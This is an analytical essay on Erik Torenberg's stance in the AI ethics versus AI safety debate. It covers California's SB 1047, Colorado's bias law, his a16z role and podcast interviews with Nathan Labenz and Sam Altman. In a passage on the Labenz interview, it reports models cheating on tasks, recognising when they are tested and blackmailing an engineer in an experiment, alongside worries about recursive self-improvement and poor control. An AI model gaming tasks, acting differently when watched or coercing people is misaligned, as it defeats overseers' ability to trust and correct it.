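AI ethics advocates have a better case than Torenberg's list of their concerns suggests. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The worst program was wrong about roughly a third of darker-skinned women and less than 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men. In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for a theft he hadn't committed, after face recognition software wrongly matched him to security footage. Neither example depends on a forecast about superintelligence or an objection to capitalism. Torenberg's own complaint about Gemini is also that an AI system treated people differently by race.

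Some of these critics had already noticed that the other two camps have much in common, but drew the opposite lesson. In *Effective obfuscation*, Molly White calls both EA and e/acc a thin philosophical veneer on the industry's "same old impulses". A public alliance between the two against concern about bias would have confirmed her suspicion that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from present harms.

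Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalls the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's discovery that the two communities "despise each other". Months earlier, Aaronson had thought the two terms meant more or less the same thing. But Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, treat the two camps as stereotypes and set out where their members' views differ and overlap. A researcher can worry about both biased hiring software and losing control of a powerful model, and testing by outsiders would help with both. Labenz had regretted the rivalry between ethics and safety, whereas Torenberg wanted his side to win it.

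### California and Colorado

When he wrote, a fight over AI regulation had already begun in California. In February 2024 the state senator Scott Wiener had introduced SB 1047, a safety bill for the AI models that are most expensive to train. It would have required developers to write and follow a plan for preventing catastrophes, such as a mass-casualty attack, and to be able to shut a model down. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on extinction risk, co-sponsored the bill. Andreessen Horowitz, which Torenberg later joined, opposed it.

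The state senate passed the bill on 21 May, four weeks after the Bankless debate. By then the tone was hostile. From the New World, an accelerationist newsletter, called the Center for AI Safety an extremist organisation and noted that Bankman-Fried had funded it. Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* (2024) said the bill would gradually kill the most advanced open-source AI, because developers would be liable for crimes other people committed with their models. Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* replied that the shutdown rule covered only copies still in the developer's possession, and that small companies could modify a released model without running any of the tests.

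The safety researchers Torenberg hoped to recruit disagreed about the bill. OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic said after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Aaronson, who had just finished a period working on safety at OpenAI, was the kind of ally Torenberg had described. He broke with OpenAI's position in *In Support of SB 1047*, strongly backing the bill and noting that Wiener had revised it after consulting nearly every faction in AI. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed the bill from the start, argued in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* that its supporters still hadn't met the burden of proof. The camps disagreed about who should have to prove what before a law passes, as Torenberg's guests had in the pause debate, and agreement about nuclear power did not resolve that.

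Democrats on the House science committee also objected to the bill. From the New World's *Need to Know* quotes their complaint that it dealt with hypothetical existential risks "while largely ignoring demonstrable AI risks". This is the AI ethics argument, and opponents of regulation were happily using it against a safety bill. For a few months, accelerationists had a working alliance with people who prioritized AI ethics, against the effective altruists.

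Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and one of his reasons gives Torenberg some support. Newsom said the bill singled out models by their size and cost and ignored whether anyone was using them for critical decisions or in high-risk settings. AI ethics advocates would choose what to regulate roughly by those uses. A year later, though, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder safety bill by the same senator, which *Eric Neyman's Shortform* calls the best AI safety bill passed anywhere in the country.

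Colorado fits Torenberg's warning better. AI ethics advocates won there in 2024, the same year that safety advocates lost in California. On 17 May, less than a month after the Bankless debate, Governor Jared Polis signed a law against algorithmic discrimination. It required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent unlawful bias in AI that plays a large part in deciding who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care.

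Their victory didn't last, and the law's opponents didn't need an alliance with effective altruists to get it narrowed. Polis had signed it with reservations, and companies complained about the cost of compliance. Legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026. In May 2026, before the law had applied, they replaced it with a narrower one due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the general duty to prevent discrimination and relies mainly on telling people when an automated system has influenced a decision about them.

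The Trump administration's restrictions on AI models in 2026 had much more to do with safety than with ethics. Torenberg had reason in 2024 to think that regulators cared more about bias than about catastrophe, but he didn't allow for a change of government or for how quickly the models would improve.

### Unity in public, argument in private

Under Torenberg's plan, researchers would argue about alignment in private, and the people who would live with the results wouldn't know how serious the argument was. He could say that he was asking for no more than coalitions often do, as when cabinet ministers argue behind closed doors and then defend the decision together. But voters can remove a cabinet, and they have no such power over AI researchers. If a researcher told colleagues in private that the chance of catastrophe was 5 per cent, and told legislators in public that the two camps agreed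 on nearly everything, both statements could be true. The legislators would still be misled about the risk, which is what they most need to know.

His plan for the two groups to disagree in private, which he published openly, also fits poorly with his work as a host. His best episodes on AI put people who disagreed about extinction in front of an audience. In the essay he was less respectful of argument, dismissing the long discussions on effective altruists' favourite forums as "thinly veiled rule by committee".

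The idea never caught on. In 2026, Leicht complained in *Failing the Future* that accelerationists' political operatives were still refighting old battles against "doomers" and trying to defeat state bills even vaguely related to safety. Some technological optimists also did not want to side with either movement. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, had written in *Neither EA nor e/acc is what we need to build the future* that he found EA's preoccupation with disaster exhausting and understood the backlash, but he did not join it.

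The readers who commented under Torenberg's essay mostly did not discuss the alliance, and none defended AI ethics. One was baffled by his remark that libertarians, like effective altruists, only want to make arguments and won't defend themselves. This reader replied that libertarians are few but fund and run policy foundations, and that their opposition to coercion limits how they can retaliate. Another recommended Zvi Mowshowitz's critique of Beff Jezos as a more legitimate criticism of e/acc. Another asked whether the burden of proof could rest on regulation while people stayed thoughtful about the harm technology can do, and then, "Are we accelerating just for the sake of accelerating?"

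Torenberg promised to "further flesh out" the disagreement over AI safety in a future post, but he seems not to have done so. The five newsletters he sent between January 2025 and early 2026 cover the presidential inauguration, his 35th birthday, a retreat, his move to a16z and his plans for the year. If the follow-up exists, it dates from the last eight months of 2024. In *2026 Scheming*, the post about his plans, he says he wants to be "more intellectually rigorous" and to revive his group chats, but he doesn't mention AI safety.

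## What has he said and done about AI since joining Andreessen Horowitz?

On 21 April 2025 Andreessen Horowitz announced that it was buying Turpentine and making Torenberg a general partner, one of the people who choose the firm's investments. Andreessen and Torenberg (2025) wrote in the announcement, *Introducing Erik Torenberg*, that he would also help lead the firm's media and networks. According to the firm, he now runs its marketing and "ecosystem" departments.

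Torenberg was close to the firm before he joined. It had backed Product Hunt in 2014, and Andreessen wrote that he and Torenberg had spoken nearly every day since 2019, a period that includes Torenberg's 2023 debates about Andreessen's ideas. Andreessen also credited him with helping to cause "the vibe shift" through private group chats. Andreessen didn't define the phrase, which people in technology usually apply to Silicon Valley's turn to the right.

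Labenz carried on with The Cognitive Revolution, the show Torenberg had suggested, and Torenberg became a visitor to it. When the two recorded together in autumn 2025, Torenberg called himself a long-time podcast partner "with you leading Cognitive Revolution", and Labenz told his listeners that Torenberg was "from the a16z Podcast".

### Is AI slowing down?

That recording is the fullest account of what has interested Torenberg about AI since he changed jobs. The firm released it on 14 October as *Is AI Slowing Down?* (Labenz and Torenberg, 2025), and Labenz re-released it as *Is AI Stalling Out?* on The Cognitive Revolution. Torenberg had sent Labenz a podcast interview with Cal Newport, a computer scientist who argued that AI was making students lazy and that progress on language models had stalled.

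Torenberg summarized Newport's history of the field and asked Labenz to correct it. In that summary, training models on far more data had produced large jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The returns then shrank and GPT-5 disappointed people, so, on this account, nobody needed to worry about what came next.

Labenz accepted the part about laziness, and admitted to some of it himself, but rejected the rest. He said nobody had shown that making models bigger had stopped working, but the companies had found they could improve faster by training models to reason at length. Such models had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while GPT-4 had struggled with high school maths. A Google system had also proposed the right answer to a virology problem that scientists had solved but not yet published. He turned out to be right. By December 2026,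 Torenberg and Horowitz were discussing machine-written proofs of 250,000 pages with Sam Altman.

Torenberg then asked why opinion had turned against GPT-5, and suggested that if the gains were in advanced mathematics and physics, most users would never notice them. Labenz added that OpenAI had botched the launch, because a faulty router sent every question to the weaker of two models.

Torenberg also said he was hearing less talk about *AI 2027*, a forecast of superhuman AI within a few years, and that some people had moved their predicted dates later. He cited a finding by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, that programmers worked more slowly with AI, and thought there was perhaps less reason to fear mass replacement soon. Labenz replied that METR had chosen almost the hardest case for AI, because the programmers knew their large code bases intimately, the models were a couple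 of generations old, and many participants had barely used the tools.

Labenz's best example of AI's effect on jobs was customer service. An AI agent made by the software company Intercom was resolving about 65 per cent of customers' requests, up from 55 per cent three or four months earlier. If human staff handle the other 35 per cent, requests must nearly triple to keep all the staff busy (1 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 2.9). If the agent resolves 90 per cent, requests must rise tenfold, and customers won't have ten times as many problems. Software might be different, since people may want ten or a hundred times as much of it. Torenberg asked whether there would be more or fewer engineers in five years, and Labenz expected fewer.

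Just before that question, Labenz had raised a more serious concern. OpenAI had found that its o3 model could complete roughly 40 per cent of a set of code changes made by its own research engineers. He said he was "not super comfortable" with companies tipping into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, while control over the models was still so poor. Torenberg had brought up recursive self-improvement himself, but he didn't pursue the worry. Later Labenz talked for several minutes about models that cheat on tasks, recognise when they are being tested, or blackmail an engineer in an experiment, and Torenberg's next question was about Chinese models. He moved on at the two places where Labenz was most alarmed, though an interviewer with a list of topics has to move on eventually.

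His own strongest claim was economic. He said that some people feared AI was moving too fast, but that there was also a concern, perhaps a growing one, that it might not move fast enough. Seven technology companies made up a third of the stock market, he said, and spending on AI infrastructure exceeded 1 per cent of GDP, so "we are kind of relying on some of this progress" to sustain the economy. This is a good reason to fear a slump, but it isn't evidence that faster progress is safe. It could equally worry a safety advocate, because a country whose savings depend on AI will find it hard to stop if something goes wrong.

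Labenz's reply partly undercut the claim. He calls himself an "adoption accelerationist, hyperscaling pauser", meaning that he wants people to use existing AI everywhere and companies to hold off on building much larger systems. He thought existing methods, patiently applied, could automate 50 to 80 per cent of work within five to ten years. If so, much of the benefit doesn't depend on a race to build the most advanced systems, although the share prices may depend on it.

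He was surprised that protectionism had been so slow to appear. Senator Josh Hawley had recently proposed banning self-driving cars nationwide, and Labenz thought supporters of a ban would struggle to defend 30,000 road deaths a year to protect drivers' incomes. Torenberg had made much the same argument in 2023 but didn't repeat it this time.

When Torenberg asked about a claim that 80 per cent of AI start-ups use Chinese open models, Labenz said it was probably true only of start-ups that use open models, and that most start-ups pay for American commercial ones. He granted that the best open models were now Chinese and might contain backdoors, but he opposed splitting the world into two separate technologies because that would make it harder for each side to know what the other had. He also thought "the real other are the AIs, not the Chinese". Torenberg offered no opinion on this.

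Torenberg wanted to finish on "an uplifting note" and asked about education and healthcare. On education, Labenz described sharing his screen with ChatGPT and asking it questions as he read biology papers, but warned about students who skip the learning. On healthcare, he described a team of AI agents that had designed treatments for new strains of COVID, but warned about biological weapons. He also said that the scarcest resource was "a positive vision for the future", and recommended that people write hopeful fiction.

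### Infinite doing

Eleven months later, Torenberg published something like a positive vision of his own. *Incubating The Horowitz Andreessen Academy* (Torenberg, 2026) announces a full-time private school in San Francisco for people who have just left high school. He writes that the internet made it possible to know anything and that AI "makes it possible to do anything", so people are entering "an age of infinite doing", limited only by their creativity.

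That is an advertisement, and it shouldn't be relied on too much as a forecast. The useful part is his view that the best homework assignments are now problems too hard to solve without AI, or problems that AI can't yet solve. Students would write the second kind, with solutions, to create data sets. This is a sensible answer to Newport's lazy students, if the students still do enough of the thinking. It may also suit the school's founding partners, which include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, since AI companies need hard problems with known answers to train and test their models.

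### The firm's politics

Andreessen Horowitz has its own AI policy, and Torenberg's job there doesn't show that he agrees with all of it. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) call bad government policy the greatest threat to "Little Tech", their name for start-ups. On AI, the firm's slogan is "regulate use, not development". It means that the law should punish someone who uses a model to commit fraud, for example, but shouldn't require its developers to get permission before building it. This works well for harms with an identifiable culprit, but badly for the loss of control that Labenz was worried about, which could begin inside a laboratory before any customer has used the model.

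The firm also supports federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. Supporters argue that a small company can't afford to comply with fifty different sets of rules. Opponents reply that Congress has passed no general AI law, so preemption could remove the states' rules and put little in their place. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation.

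A month later the firm helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates). It began with more than $100 million in commitments, and its other backers included Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill.

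Torenberg's role has been to interview the people who make the firm's case. In a16z's *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, he talked to Collin McCune, who runs the firm's government affairs, and Matt Perault, its head of AI policy, about licensing, proposals to ban open-source models and the failed moratorium. The published outline uses partisan wording, listing the debate since 2023 under "hearings, fear narratives, and executive actions".

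He also hosted Andreessen and Horowitz at a 2025 meeting for the firm's own investors, where they discussed AI policy and what a16z calls its "bipartisan approach to Washington". He could ask them to explain their views, but few people would expect him to press them hard, because both men are his bosses.

In November 2025 the guest was David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. a16z crypto's *Trump's Tech Czar on Crypto, AI, and American Innovation* lists Andreessen, Horowitz and Torenberg as the interviewers. In its summary in *David Sacks* (2025), a16z credits the speakers jointly with exposing a "regulatory capture playbook being pushed by certain AI companies". Sacks had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture a few weeks earlier. Torenberg had warned about regulatory capture in 2023, so he may well have agreed, but the summary is the firm's wording and doesn't distinguish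 his views from those of the other three. a16z also reran the conversation as *Replay 2025*.

### Two interviews with Sam Altman

Torenberg didn't challenge Altman on safety or regulation when he and Horowitz interviewed him in October 2025. This interview is the clearest test of whether Torenberg challenges powerful guests, because the transcript in a16z's *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire* names each speaker. Torenberg asked for Altman's latest thinking on safety, and Altman said, "I expect some really bad stuff to happen because of the technology". Neither host asked what he had in mind. Horowitz said this had been true of technologies "all the way back to fire".

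Torenberg next asked which regulatory frameworks were right, "or the ones we shouldn't be thinking about". Altman thought most regulation had a lot of downside, but he wanted careful safety testing only for models with extremely superhuman abilities. Horowitz argued for waiting until such models were close, saying that earlier rules would hold America back while China carried on. After about three and a half minutes on safety and regulation, Torenberg moved on to copyright without asking the obvious question of how anyone outside the companies would know when such models were close. At the end he told Altman, "We're lucky to be partners along for the ride". Andreessen Horowitz owns shares in OpenAI.

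Altman came back on 6 December 2026 with a different message. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he told Horowitz and Torenberg humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", the point at which AI advances beyond human understanding and control. He called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist" but said his confidence that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people was "not super-high". He wanted limits on how fast and how far it could go, and a cap on how much more intelligent than people models may become. The cap would not be permanent, because he expects people to get smarter too.

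According to a Chinese translation of the interview, 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), OpenAI had proposed that week to define the cap using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. More capable models have lower perplexity, so the cap on intelligence would set a minimum perplexity. OpenAI would combine this with safety evaluations. It would need them because perplexity is another way of expressing what researchers call loss, and Labenz had pointed out to Torenberg a year earlier that nobody knows what abilities a given loss corresponds to.

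Altman asked whether his hosts would like things to go more slowly. Horowitz admitted that the pace worried him somewhat. He said today's encryption is safe because nobody has found a way to break it, and AI might find one before the replacement is ready. He added that no company could stop alone, so every leading laboratory would have to agree. In 2025 he had argued for waiting until the danger was near, and he evidently thinks it is nearer now, so this isn't quite a reversal. But a limit on self-improvement is a rule about development, and under his firm's slogan governments should leave development alone.

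Just before this, one of the hosts had told Altman that "we" are accelerationists too, but that earlier technologies had given people time to deal with the harms and AI does not. That would be a notable concession if it came from Torenberg. Neither 凤凰网's first translation nor its second, *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026), identifies the speaker, but Horowitz is likelier because he answered Altman's follow-up. It is also unclear which host asked whether open-source models could stop power from concentrating in a few companies.

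### An investor's forum

Torenberg had his own money in AI companies long before 2025. But Turpentine now belongs to a firm that lobbies on AI, funds election campaigns and owns stakes in the companies whose leaders it interviews. Listeners can't easily tell whether an interviewer skipped a question because it was dull or to protect the firm's interests.

Mike Masnick, a technology writer, doubts that the firm's stated politics are sincere. In a June 2026 post collected in Techdirt's *a16z*, he writes that the Little Tech case "always rang hollow" because Andreessen had sat on Meta's board for years. He thinks Andreessen and Horowitz backed Trump for access and power. Masnick was criticizing the two founders, not Torenberg's interviewing. An investor can sit on Meta's board and honestly want light rules for start-ups, but Meta often wants light rules too, and talk of Little Tech makes that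 easy to forget.

The firm is open about why it owns media. Andreessen and Torenberg recall that it sometimes called itself "a media company that monetizes via investing", and Andreessen praised Torenberg for building media that help founders and "give an edge for investing". Founders get an audience, and the firm meets promising people early. Many people in technology also distrust journalists and prefer "going direct", or speaking to the public through their own channels. Labenz teased Torenberg about this habit in October 2025. A standard notice on the firm's site says that views in its podcasts belong to the individuals who express them. Being open about the investment motive is better than hiding it, but it confirms the critics' premise that the shows exist partly to serve the investments.

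The firm also hosts critical guests. It gave Labenz about an hour and a half, in which he worried about self-improving AI and doubted the value of chip export controls. The episodes listed beside a16z's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* include one in which Torenberg talks to Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days in 2023 and now works on alignment, and Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind. Another is the debate between Buterin and Verdon, which someone else hosted. Labenz also questioned Perault about the firm's policies on his own show, The Cognitive Revolution, in the episode *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*.

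Torenberg's pause debate included someone who was there to disagree, a format that has become rarer. Three people from the same firm interviewed Sacks, and a colleague interviewed McCune and Perault. Labenz would have been a useful addition to either conversation.
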